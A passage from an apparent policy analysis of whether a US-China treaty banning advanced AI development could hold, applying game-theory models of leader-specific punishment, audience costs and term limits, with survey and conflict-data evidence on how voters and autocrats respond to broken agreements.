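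The model implies that an enthusiastic president negotiating the ban in 2031 would struggle to sign one that a sceptical successor would ratify. A sceptical president could more easily sign a modest ban that both parties would accept. But a modest ban might set its limit too high to prevent a dangerous system, and ratification by both parties would then be of little use.

Spycher rules out renegotiation after the election, so a successor who dislikes the terms can only reject them. Rejection also has milder consequences than it would for AI, because the two countries just go back to choosing their own emissions. In the model, greater environmental damage makes the brown party willing to ratify a green government's treaty at higher levels of polarisation. If both American parties feared an open race, they could probably accept the same ban despite disagreeing about much else. That common ground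 would disappear if they disagreed about whether superintelligence was dangerous at all.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's results imply that a sceptical president is least likely to sign close to an election. Together with Spycher's, they suggest that the most durable ban would come from a sceptical president early in a term, when signing loses fewer votes per year of benefit. Spycher cites some support for this timing: Cazals and Sauquet found in 2015 that governments often put off ratifying costly environmental treaties until after an election. Developing countries, for which ratification costs less, sometimes ratify beforehand to gain benefits such as foreign aid. An AI ban would probably be costly for the United States, so a president who opened talks a year before an election might well leave the final decision until after it.

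## Re-election, term limits and punishment aimed at the leader

Elections can give a president a reason to keep a strong ban, though they can also tempt a president to sign a weak one. If voters throw out leaders who break the agreement, presidents who want to stay in office will comply even if they care little about the distant future. This incentive depends on how other countries respond to a breach, and it fails for a leader whom term limits bar from running again.

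### Punishing the leader instead of the country

In March 1999, as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, President Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the Yugoslav people, only with their leaders' policy. McGillivray and Smith treat such statements as a strategy of leader-specific punishment, in which a state refuses to cooperate with the leader who broke an agreement but will cooperate with that leader's successors. They also cite Jordan, where King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War. When Hussein died in February 1999, those states quickly offered his son money and trade, although the son changed few if any policies.

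In their model, the leaders of two countries play the prisoner's dilemma in every period. The citizens of each country see the result and either keep their leader or pay a cost K to install a new one. Leaders receive the country's payoff, plus the office value Ψ for each period they hold power. Each leader cooperates unless one of the two current leaders has previously cheated a cooperating partner, and citizens replace a leader who has done so.

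Citizens do this because it restores cooperation. If they keep a cheater for good, their country receives $T+\delta P/(1-\delta)$. If they replace the cheater at once, it receives $T-K+\delta R/(1-\delta)$. Replacement is worthwhile if

$$K \le (R-P)\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

McGillivray and Smith call a leader accountable if K is below this limit. With the textbook payoffs and a δ of 0.97, citizens would accept a K of up to 32, about 32 times what restraint adds each year. Elections make K small, but it can be large under a dictator, whose removal may take a civil war.

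A leader who keeps the agreement receives $(R+\Psi)/(1-\delta)$. A leader who breaks it receives $T+\Psi$ now and then $\delta R/(1-\delta)$, because the successor goes back to cooperating. The country's later payoffs are the same in both cases, so the cheater loses only the job. The leader complies if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T+\Psi-R}.$$

With T = 4, R = 3 and Ψ = 10, the threshold is 1/11, compared with 1/2 under the ordinary grim trigger. If a secret advance is worth 10, the threshold is 7/17 (about 0.41), compared with 7/8 under the grim trigger.

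The threshold is lower than the grim trigger's whenever Ψ is greater than $R-P$, that is, when leaders value their job more than the difference between restraint and a race. McGillivray and Smith think this is usually true, and say a leader would be unlikely to give up power for something like a trade agreement. It is less obvious for AI. If an open race is a disaster with a payoff of −6, then $R-P$ is 9, and valuing office at 10 lowers the threshold only from 1/10 to 1/11.

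In the model, the audience cost, meaning the domestic political penalty for breaking a public commitment, follows from the voters' own interests even when the breach benefits the country. This answers the old objection that voters wouldn't punish a leader for a breach they wanted. Suppose replacing a president lowers the country's payoff by 0.5. The country gets 3.5 in a year when the president cheats and the voters then replace the president, but only 3 in a year of restraint. Voters would therefore like the president to cheat, and would vote the president out afterwards to get cooperation back. They couldn't arrange this in advance by promising to look after the president, because the other country would expect the cheating and stop cooperating.

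Leader-specific punishment is also more credible than a grim trigger, which is a threat never to cooperate again after a violation. Once a permanent race has begun, both countries would prefer to end it, so that threat may not be credible. Leader-specific punishment lets them resume cooperation under a new leader while still punishing the one who cheated.

McGillivray and Smith acknowledge that this is hard to test, because leaders who expect voters to remove them seldom cheat. They offer John Major's government as a possible case. After it took Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992, its support fell by about 15% and never recovered, although the economy was doing well. But currency markets had forced Britain out, so voters may have been punishing a failure of economic management more than a broken commitment.

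### How much a leader has to lose

The threshold of 1/11 is for voters and leaders with the same discount factor, δ. Voters with a δ of 1/11 would replace a cheater only if doing so lowered their payoff by 0.1 or less. The model therefore works best with patient voters and an impatient leader, which is roughly the situation people worry about with a long ban.

In the model, a compliant leader also stays in office for ever. With an exit hazard of 0.2 a year, the leader is less certain to receive the value of office in later years, so the leader's effective discount factor of 0.776 replaces δ in the condition. If Ψ is 10, this leader would refuse a secret advance worth up to 37.6, compared with 6.5 for the selfish leader under the grim trigger. Fear of losing office can therefore make up for much of a leader's lack of concern for the future.

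An American president has less to lose, because voters can take away at most one more term. Suppose the election is a year away, a compliant president has an even chance of winning, and a breach makes defeat certain. With a δ of 0.97, a four-year term starting next year is worth 3.7 times Ψ. The expected loss from a breach is half of that, or about 18.5 when Ψ is 10, so the president would refuse a prize of up to 21.5.

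Defeat is rarely that certain. If a breach only lowers the president's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the expected loss from leaving office is 3.7. The president also expects to lose about 1.5 because China would refuse to cooperate with the same president for another four years. The total of 5.2 is enough to deter the president from taking the ordinary prize, a gain of 1, but not the large one, a gain of 7. The result depends heavily on how many voters would change their minds over a broken treaty.

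The gap between elections is another weakness, and it could matter a great deal for an AI ban. McGillivray and Smith assume that citizens judge their leader after every period, and say that less frequent elections would change little. But in Gan's model of a pause, a secret programme needs at most twelve months to overtake the leading country, while a president who breaks the ban just after an election does not face voters again for almost four years. China could not wait that long for voters to act, and voters cannot punish a breach that nobody has discovered.

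### When only one leader answers to voters

If either leader is unaccountable, McGillivray and Smith find that cooperation again requires $\delta \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$. This condition applies to a ban between the United States and China, because Chinese citizens have no easy way to replace the general secretary of the Communist Party. A Chinese leader who broke the ban would lose American cooperation but probably not the job.

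This is less discouraging than it sounds, because McGillivray and Smith give both countries the same discount factor. If the leaders differ in patience, each has to meet only their own condition. Suppose the prize is 10, the Chinese leader's effective discount factor is 0.97 and the American president's is 0.776. The Chinese leader meets the ordinary threshold of 7/8 without the threat of punishment by voters. The president falls short of it but meets the lower threshold of 0.41, which applies because voters would punish a breach, so the ban holds.

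That combination depends on Chinese leaders expecting to rule for a long time, which is uncertain. It also makes a Chinese breach harder to repair. McGillivray and Smith predict that relations with an unaccountable cheater will stay hostile until that leader falls or dies. Jordan's neighbours withheld aid for eight years. If China broke the ban under a leader who then governed for another fifteen years, the United States would have to either forgive the breach or race for all fifteen years.

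### A president's last term

McGillivray and Smith do not consider term limits, but their payoffs show what would happen. Take a president in the last year of a second term, facing only leader-specific punishment. The gain from breaking the ban is

$$\left(T+\Psi+\frac{\delta R}{1-\delta}\right)-\left(R+\Psi+\frac{\delta R}{1-\delta}\right)=T-R.$$

This is positive at every level of patience, because the president will leave office in any case and the other country will resume cooperation with the next president.

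Concern for the country does not restrain a last-year president either if China promises to forgive the next one. Under the grim trigger, a last-year president with some residual concern (ω) holds back because a race would hurt the country later. Forgiveness removes that later harm, so even a president who gave future years their full weight would conclude that the country gained $T-R$ and lost nothing.

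A president who breaks the ban earlier in the last term faces China's response for the rest of that term. The deterrent is the same as for a selfish leader with a fixed leaving date, even if the president cares about the country's future. A president with four years left would refuse the ordinary prize but take the large one, and a president with two years left would take either. Congress could strengthen the deterrent by removing the president early, but the Senate has never convicted a president in an impeachment trial.

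The obvious remedy is for China to go on punishing the United States after the guilty president has left. Conconi and colleagues assume this kind of punishment in their model of war: once either side attacks, the two countries fight for ever, whoever governs them. If voters also remove any leader who attacks and keep any leader who doesn't, the threshold in the letters used here is

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P+\Psi}.$$

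The next table compares the two kinds of punishment, using the textbook payoffs and an office value of 10. As in both models, leaders give full weight to the years after they leave office.

| Lowest δ at which the leader complies | Other country punishes only the leader | Other country punishes the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Leader who can stand again and would lose office after a breach | 1/11 | 1/12 |
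| Term-limited leader in the last period | None is high enough | 1/2 |
| Leader whom nobody can remove | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Punishing the whole country instead of only its leader makes no difference to a leader whom nobody can remove. It deters other leaders better, especially term-limited ones, but it weakens voters' reason to act. If the race would continue under a new president, voters lose K by replacing the old one and gain nothing. Conconi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that voters can commit to rewarding peaceful leaders and dismissing aggressive ones. McGillivray and Smith explain why voters would dismiss a cheater, but their explanation requires the other country to forgive the next leader.

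China might try to punish only the president for a breach in a first term and the whole country for a breach in a second. But China would also suffer from a continuing race, so it would struggle to refuse a new president who offered to restore the ban. Punishing the president's party might be more practical. McGillivray and Smith leave open whether the responsible agent is a leader, a coalition, a party or a whole bureaucracy. If China refused to cooperate with any successor from the same party, a last-term president who wanted that party to win again would have something to lose, and voters could still end the punishment by electing the opposition.

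Without an arrangement like this, the problem could spread to first terms. If voters expected every second-term president to break the ban, they would have a good reason never to re-elect anyone. First-term presidents would then be in their last term too, and would have no more reason to comply than second-term presidents. American voters often re-elect presidents, so they evidently don't reason this way now, but they have never had to protect an agreement of this kind.

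Under Plan A's timetable, a president who signed the deal and won a second term would be in office for the first two years of the full pause but could not run again. The next president could run for re-election in 2040 and would have more to lose from a breach.

### What a new president would inherit

In McGillivray and Smith's model, a new leader restores the situation before the breach. That is plausible for Jordan, since its neighbours could restart aid whenever they liked. But an AI programme leaves behind trained models, better algorithms, extra chips and researchers who know what worked. A new American president could sincerely want to return to the ban and still govern a country several years ahead of China in AI.

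With the textbook payoffs, the ban is worth 3 a year to China and a race is worth 2, so China would then resume cooperation only if the American lead reduced the ban's value to China by no more than 1 a year. If the reduction were larger, China would keep racing whoever won the election. American voters would gain nothing by replacing the president who cheated, so the president would not fear losing office, and the threshold would return from 1/11 to 1/2.

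If China did resume cooperation, the United States would keep some of its lead. Let that lead be worth $g$ a year to the United States. A re-electable leader who gives the years after office full weight then complies only if

$$T-R \le (\Psi-g)\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

If a leader values a national lead in general AI as much as staying in office, the threat of losing office won't deter them from breaking the ban. Concern for the country then makes the leader less reliable, because a patriotic president might accept defeat at the next election in exchange for a lasting national advantage.

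The new president could offer to give up the gains. Inspectors could watch technicians delete a model and dismantle a data centre, but they couldn't be sure that no copy existed, and researchers would still know the methods they had learned. The two countries might instead agree to let China catch up before both stopped again. That could restore the balance, but it would raise the level of AI that the ban permits, and a few breaches repaired this way would use up much of the safety margin. A new president also couldn't reverse a breach that had already produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

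Punishment aimed at the leader could therefore work when a president has exceeded the limit on chips, blocked inspections or begun a forbidden training run that others discover early. It offers little protection once a forbidden AI programme has succeeded.

### Renewable terms and short memories

Leaders who face re-election can find it easier to cooperate on a long ban than rulers who expect to govern for ever. Conconi and Sahuguet show this for cooperation between two countries that last for ever, comparing policymakers who live for ever with policymakers whose terms are limited but renewable. A permanent ruler who cheats loses only the benefits of cooperation, but a politician who has to win another term may lose the job as well. In the table above, this is the difference between 1/2 and 1/12.

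The result depends on how voters judge their leaders. Conconi and colleagues explain that if voters give too much weight to recent events and the two countries hold elections at different times, policymakers may collude to win re-election, which makes cooperation less efficient.

Two leaders could collude by taking turns breaking the ban. Suppose the United States and another democracy had both joined it. The other country could ignore forbidden American systems in a year when their economic benefits would help the president win, and the president could do the same before the other country's election. With the textbook payoffs, each country would get 4 in its own election year and 1 in its partner's, an average of 2.5. Steady restraint would give each country 3, so both countries would lose from the arrangement even though both leaders would benefit. Term limits may improve cooperation in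 this case, because a leader who can't stand again has no use for an election-year boom.

This sort of voting is quite plausible. Burke's finding that leaders are more likely to stay in office after a year of good economic luck suggests that voters reward recent results. Conconi and colleagues find that when voters judge a leader on results alone, the early gains from conflict give an aggressive leader an electoral boost. The long-term political damage from conflict can still outweigh that boost. Under an AI ban, however, a president could use the forbidden systems to raise growth before the election, and the race and its dangers would come afterwards.

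### Conflict when a leader cannot stand again

The best-known test of how term limits affect relations between states looks at military conflict. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014) collected the term limits of 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 and combined them with records of militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Each observation is a pair of countries in a given year.

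Conconi and colleagues use the same data to estimate the yearly chance of a dispute. They control for distance, shared borders, alliances, the military balance, major-power status and the year.

| Pair of countries | Predicted chance of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first term with another allowed | 0.24% |
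| Two democracies, at least one leader term-limited | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| One democracy and one autocracy | 0.63% |

A dispute is more than three times as likely when a democratic leader can't stand again as it is between democracies without term limits. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one dispute is roughly 15%, compared with 5% without term limits. The chance for term-limited leaders is statistically indistinguishable from that for autocracies.

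Democracies with term limits may differ from other democracies in ways the controls miss. Comparing first and last terms is more convincing because those leaders serve under similar constitutions, and the chance is still about twice as high in the last term. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the gap between 0.16% and 0.24% could be random.

The pattern fits the model, in which term-limited leaders behave like autocrats and first-term leaders fall in between. But Conconi and colleagues built the model to explain these findings, so the fit is not an independent test. Their data on pairs of countries also do not show which country started a dispute, so a term-limited leader might be the target of more disputes rather than start more.

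Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, did separate the two. They studied 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000, using 7,381 yearly observations of pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. Leaders in their final permitted term were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year, when the average chance was 1%. In the main analysis this result was significant only at the 10% level, though a second method that allowed for lasting differences between pairs gave stronger support. The evidence was mixed on whether other countries target such leaders more often.

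Outside recessions, a binding term limit raised the chance that a leader would start a dispute by about one percentage point. During recessions, it had no significant effect, because leaders who could stand again also became more aggressive. Zeigler and colleagues interpret that aggression as an attempt to distract voters from economic trouble. Their main measure of recession includes any year with output below its long-term trend, which is broader than the usual meaning, but they got similar results when they counted only years of falling output. If the same pattern applied to an AI ban, a president seeking re-election in a weak economy might be no safer than one in a last term.

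Term limits may also weaken a president's threats. *Lame Ducks and Coercive Diplomacy* (Haynes, 2012) examined disputes that presidential democracies had started since the Second World War. The targets were more likely to resist if the president could not stand again, which suggests that they doubted the threat, but the final outcomes were no different. Under a ban, China might likewise doubt that a departing president would respond to a breach, but Haynes's results give no reason to assume that it would gain from acting on that doubt.

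*Term Limits, Leader Preferences, and Interstate Conflict* (Carter and Nordstrom, 2017) found the opposite effect on the number of conflicts. Using a new yearly measure of each leader's position, it showed that term-limited leaders were, on average, less likely to start conflicts than leaders who could stand again. The result held for dovish democratic leaders but not for hawkish ones. Once elections no longer constrain leaders, their own preferences may matter more. A last-term president could keep an unpopular ban out of fear of superintelligence, or abandon a popular one to try to win the AI race.

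The United States may also be an exception to the pattern across many countries. *Presidential political ambition and US foreign conflict behavior, 1816–2010* (McBride, DiLorenzo and Ray, 2016) used quarterly data on whether presidents still had political ambitions and found that ambitious presidents were more likely to start international conflicts. This evidence is arguably more relevant to an AI ban than an average over dozens of democracies, most of which could not build frontier AI.

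Two of these studies find more conflict under term-limited leaders, and two find less for at least some leaders or countries. The theory that term limits make leaders more aggressive therefore has some support, but not enough to predict how a particular American president would behave.

### From military disputes to treaty compliance

These studies are only indirect evidence about compliance with an AI ban. Many military disputes break no agreement, and nearly all are public. Voters can judge a president who sends warships, but a president who authorises a secret training run may leave office before anyone finds out. Elections will therefore probably restrain secret breaches less than they restrain military action.

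The harm from breaking an AI ban might also come later than the harm from starting a war. A war can kill soldiers and raise taxes within months, so a president who starts one shortly before an election takes an obvious risk. Breaking a ban might first bring growth or military advantages. We cannot infer from conflict data how voters would treat a leader whose breach seemed to be benefiting the country.

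Trade policy resembles a ban more closely in one respect, because cooperation imposes visible losses on particular firms and workers at home. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' horizon and economic reforms*, studied the major trade liberalisation bills in the US Congress from the early 1970s onwards and found that electoral incentives deterred politicians from supporting liberalisation. An AI ban would similarly hurt technology firms, their investors and the places that had hoped for new data centres, while its main benefit would be a disaster that did not happen. A president seeking re-election might hear much more from the losers than from everyone else, while a last-term president could ignore them more easily. However, the trade votes concern whether politicians adopt a policy, not whether they later keep a promise to another country.

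## Do voters punish leaders who break agreements?

A president who wants another term has a reason to keep the ban only if breaking it would lose them votes. Political scientists have mostly studied this question in military crises, where a leader threatens to use force and then backs down.

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers an "audience cost", a domestic political penalty that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Because this penalty discourages bluffing, each leader can learn from the other's conduct whether the other would rather fight than settle.

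A president who announces on television that the United States will not build superintelligence has more to lose by breaking that promise than one whose officials sign a technical memorandum. A president who secretly planned to break the ban would prefer the memorandum, so China could learn something about a president's intentions from how public the promise was.

### How an audience cost changes the decision

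Let $a$ be the audience cost, in the same units as the country's payoffs. A leader who breaks the ban now gets $T-a$ instead of $T$ in the first period. The temptation falls from $T-R$ to $T-R-a$, and the grim-trigger condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R-a}{T-P-a}.$$

With the textbook payoffs, an $a$ of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, and an $a$ of 1 removes the temptation. If a secret advance is worth 10, an $a$ of 0.5 lowers the threshold only from 0.875 to 0.867. The selfish leader with an effective discount factor of 0.776 would refuse the advance only if $a$ were at least 3.5.

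In the earlier example with an office value of 10, another four-year term was worth about 37 to a president facing an election in a year, so a cost of 3.5 is equivalent to a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of winning. If China would forgive the next president, the race is a weaker deterrent and the fall has to be about 15 points.

In a close election, losing a small share of the vote can noticeably lower a president's chance of winning. Suppose the president expects half the vote, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Losing three quarters of a point cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 40%, and losing a little over one point cuts it to 35%. The same losses change the odds much less for a president who is far ahead or far behind.

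### What the survey experiments found

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence. Tomz described a hypothetical foreign crisis to Americans. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to intervene but did nothing. The United States did not fight in either version, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. People thought worse of the president who made the threat, especially if the president had escalated further before backing down. The effect appeared throughout the population and was strongest among politically active citizens.

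This comparison mixes two reactions, since voters may dislike the president's inconsistency or the threat of war itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated the two in *Decomposing Audience Costs* by adding a leader who makes the threat and carries it out. They measured the public's reaction to belligerence by comparing this leader with one who stays out, and its reaction to inconsistency by comparing this leader with one who backs down.

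Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 3,000 people in each. The table gives the changes in approval, on a seven-point scale, from the paper's supplement.

| Sample | Total effect of an empty threat | Part due to belligerence | Part due to inconsistency |
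|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original study | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| United States, 2023 | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| Average of the seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |

People in every country studied rated the leader lower for making an empty threat. The average penalty was 0.66, about a third of the standard deviation of people's answers, which is noticeable but not large. The American penalty was less than half the size of the one in the original study.

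The reaction to belligerence varied much more. Americans in the original study disliked a president who used force, but those in 2023 preferred one. That swing of 0.94 points is larger than the whole American penalty for an empty threat in 2023. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues tentatively suggest that American involvement in the war in Ukraine had made engagement more popular. Attitudes to AI could move as far during a thirty-year ban. If they moved against the ban, a president might gain more by dropping it than they lost by breaking their word.

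In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) asks whether a leader's audience cares more about consistency or about the policy itself. The last column of the table cannot fully separate the two, because hawks have a reason to prefer a leader who fights over one who backs down, whatever either promised. In the pooled results, the most dovish people took off about 0.4 points for backing down, and the most hawkish took off about 1.35. By analogy, people who fear superintelligence would be angry about a breach of the ban, while many who want it might not mind.

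An AI ban is a promise not to do something, whereas most of these experiments concern threats to act. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested both. About 2,200 people read that one country had invaded another. The president either promised to stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either stuck to that position or reversed it. Presidents who broke a promise to stay out lost support, but not as much as those who made an empty threat. So the figures for empty threats may overstate how much support a president would lose by breaking an AI ban.

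Researchers disagree about why voters punish leaders who break agreements. Levy and colleagues find that concern for the credibility of future American promises explains much of the punishment, more than doubts about the president's competence do. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, describes a study its author conducted with Nicholas Sambanis that found nearly the opposite. People in that study cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation, and the post concludes that earlier research overestimates audience costs. If this is right, a president whose secret AI programme succeeded might lose very little support, because the success would look like competence, although voters who care whether the country keeps its word would be harder to win over.

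Voters might take a promise more seriously if it is written into a formal treaty. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Wallace, in which some people learned that torturing captured fighters would violate treaties their country had joined. Learning this lowered support for torture by 0.19 points on a five-point scale on average, and by 0.23 in the United States. The effect was small, and the experiment measured support for the policy, not for a leader who had adopted it. Still, the result suggests that some voters would object more strongly to a new AI programme if they knew it broke a treaty.

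### Why historians find so few cases

All these people were reacting to hypothetical presidents. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders thought it unwise to make threats they couldn't back out of. The public cared more about what a leader did than about whether it matched an earlier statement, and cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by a democracy did not reason about its voters the way the theory predicts. Audience costs played a part in only a few cases, where they were secondary and the public had wanted a hard line from the start. The historian Marc Trachtenberg was similarly sceptical after studying a set of great-power crises.

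Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a severe penalty for bluffing don't bluff, so historians would see the largest audience costs least often. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a lack of punished leaders is consistent with both a strong deterrent and no deterrent.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimate audience costs indirectly, by treating real disputes as moves in a repeated game and finding the costs that best explain them. They conclude that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful. A country whose leader can't easily back down is more willing to start a dispute, but other countries are less willing to start one with it, and the second effect is larger. These estimates depend on the model being right, because nobody observes the costs directly.

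Another reply is that voters may punish a retreat because they want the policy, rather than because they value consistency. A president who wants support for a firm policy has to persuade people that it is necessary. This seems a more promising source of support for an AI ban. If a president spends two years explaining how superintelligence could kill everyone, voters may still object to building it after that president leaves office, whoever proposes it.

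Snyder and Borghard's point about ambiguity applies differently to a treaty, because a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP on training runs is far more precise than most military threats. A leader would struggle to claim that a run above the limit was allowed. But few voters know what a FLOP is, so a president could describe a serious breach as a technical disagreement over how to count FLOP, and most people would have no way to judge whether that was true.

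### Whether voters would find out

Most of the crises in this research were public, but a breach of an AI ban would probably be secret. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco also find that a free press is an important factor in a country's audience costs.

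Even with a free press, voters may not learn of a breach before the election. If they learn of it with probability $q$, the expected audience cost is $qa$. In Gan's model of a pause, the least monitoring that deters cheating at the start has a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time. If voters had the same chance of finding out, an audience cost of 3.5 would have an expected value of only about 1.1. To keep the expected value at 3.5, the audience cost would have to be about 11, which is a fall of about 30 percentage points in the president's chance of re-election, or roughly two and a half points of the vote in the close race described earlier. The audience cost needed is higher still, because the other side also can't respond to a breach that nobody discovers.

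China might discover an American breach without American voters hearing of it. Chinese intelligence could keep quiet to protect its sources, or Beijing could use the discovery to extract concessions in private. If Beijing did publish its evidence, the president could deny everything, and many Americans would believe their own government over China's. Public findings by an inspectorate that both countries had accepted would be much harder to dismiss. Publishing such findings could therefore strengthen the ban even if both governments already knew what they contained.

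### A breach presented as a reply to cheating

A president who restarts AI development will probably say that China did so first, and the evidence suggests that many voters would accept this reason. In an experiment by Levy and colleagues, people penalized a president less for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict if the president cited new information. When the president gave the same reason for not carrying out a threat, people rewarded the change of course.

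People also seem to want their government to treat other countries the way those countries treat it. In the seven-country study, some people read that another country had made it easier for foreign companies to buy its firms, and others read that it had made it harder. The first group was 0.44 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to relax their own country's rules. Learning that torture broke a treaty had less than half that effect, though the comparison is rough because the subjects are so different.

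For the ban to work, voters must sometimes forgive a president who breaks it. China has a reason to comply only if an American president can respond to a Chinese breach, and a president who expected to lose votes for responding might hesitate. Ideally, voters would punish an unprovoked breach and forgive a justified response, but they need to know who cheated first. A president could exploit their uncertainty by exaggerating ambiguous evidence, such as unexplained power use at a Chinese data centre. Voters might barely punish a false accusation until someone disproved it, perhaps years later.

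### Leaders who never made the promise

In the experiments, the same leader makes and breaks the commitment. A ban lasting decades would depend mostly on leaders who inherited it, and even Plan A's five-year pause would outlast the tenure of the president who signed it.

Whether voters would punish a successor for breaking the ban depends on why they punish leaders who break agreements. If they dislike hypocrisy, they would have no reason to punish a new president who never supported the ban. A president who campaigned against it would break a promise by keeping it, so voters would have a reason to punish compliance instead. If voters care about whether other countries can trust the United States, they would have reason to punish a new president for a breach too. Tomz found preliminary evidence that people care about the international reputation of "the country or leader", which does not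 separate the two motives. Levy and colleagues found concern for future American promises, which is better evidence that voters would punish a successor, but they did not test a change of president.

In McGillivray and Smith's model, voters replace a leader who cheats in order to restore cooperation, so they would punish any leader who broke the ban, even one who hadn't signed it. Real voters would probably punish a successor for breaking the ban, but less than they would punish the leader who signed it. If a successor faces half the signer's audience cost, the signer's cost has to be 7 instead of 3.5 to make a selfish successor refuse the large prize.

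The obvious remedy is to have each new leader promise to keep the ban. Presidential candidates could endorse it during the campaign, or the two heads of government could reaffirm it at a summit soon after each inauguration. A leader who later broke the ban would then be breaking their own promise. But asking for a promise gives a sceptical leader an occasion to refuse, and a refusal early in a term might do as much damage as a breach. Reaffirmation is safest when the ban is already popular, though it is least needed then. It would also do little to restrain a president in their last term.

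### Audiences without elections

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still be punished at home for breaking promises. Fearon counted kings, rival ministers and politburos among the audiences a leader might have to fear. Jessica Weeks, one of the researchers on the seven-country study, argues that autocrats face audience costs when members of the elite have the incentive and ability to act together against them and foreign governments can see that this might happen. Her analysis of military disputes suggests that democracies are no better than most autocracies at generating these costs.

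Elites have an advantage over voters in holding a leader to a ban, because senior officials might know about a secret AI programme that the public would never hear of. But those officials might also have approved the programme, in which case they would not want to punish anyone for it.

The larger difficulty in China's case is that American officials see very little of the bargaining inside the Politburo, whereas they can follow an election campaign. Even if a Chinese leader did risk removal for breaking the ban, the United States could not rely on that risk without some evidence of it. Snyder and Borghard's finding about authoritarian governments suggests that Beijing, in turn, may give little weight to the votes an American president could lose by breaking the ban.

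### Supporting a ban and voting on it

Even if polls show that signing a ban would be popular, breaking it might not lose a president an election, because people who favour a ban may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Suppose that 60% of each party's voters support the ban and that a president who keeps it would win 51% of the vote. If the president breaks it and one in twenty of the president's voters who support the ban switch to the other party, the president loses about 1.5 points. If one in ten of the rival's voters who oppose the ban switch the other way, the president gains about 2 points and ends up slightly better off, although most voters wanted the ban kept. If only one in twenty of each group switch, the president loses about half a point. The outcome depends as much on how strongly each side feels as on its size. Workers and investors who expect to gain from general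 AI may feel more strongly than people who worry about it occasionally.

Hypothetical questions may also make people seem more committed than they are. *Think Ahead*, a paper on foreign-policy surveys, argues that people imagining a war think less about its losses than people facing a real one do. The study repeats a common audience-cost experiment and adds a prompt to think about casualties. Someone asked about an imaginary AI ban might overlook the medicines or higher wages it could delay. Hypothetical questions could also make people seem less committed than they are, since an imagined superintelligence may be less frightening than one that a company says it will finish next year.

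A more useful survey would ask people to choose between two candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, and tell some respondents that one candidate had broken the ban. Researchers could vary whether China had cheated first, whether the candidate had signed the ban or inherited it, and whether the forbidden programme had succeeded. The share of people who changed their vote would be a much better estimate of $a$ than the share who say they support a ban. Researchers would learn much less about the pressure on the leader from the same survey in China, because people there can't vote the general secretary out.

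## Autocrats, coups and unscheduled successions

Whether China would be a more patient party to a ban than the United States depends on how secure autocrats are and whether security makes them keep their promises. A leader whom voters cannot remove can still lose power to a coup, party rivals or illness. Foreigners can easily overlook these risks because they aren't scheduled, as elections are.

### Why a secure ruler might take the long view

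*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but fought off the bandits who raided it. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. While a bandit who is passing through takes everything, a "stationary bandit" does better by taking a share each year, which leaves people a reason to produce. He will even pay for public order if it increases his takings.

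This works only while the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose seizing a factory would bring in 100, while leaving it alone brings in 10 a year in tax, starting now. With a discount factor δ of 0.97, a selfish ruler seizes the factory if the yearly chance of losing power is above about 7%.

Breaking an AI ban is a similar choice. With the textbook payoffs, a selfish ruler with an exit hazard of 5% would refuse a secret advance worth up to 14.7, but would take the large prize of 10 if the hazard were above about 9.8%.

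Even a secure ruler has a smaller stake in the country's economy than its citizens do. In Olson's theory, a ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income stops spending on public goods once another dollar would raise that income by less than three dollars. Citizens as a whole would want more spending than that. A ruler who weighed the risks of AI in the same way would count only a third of any economic damage, though presumably all of the risk to their own life.

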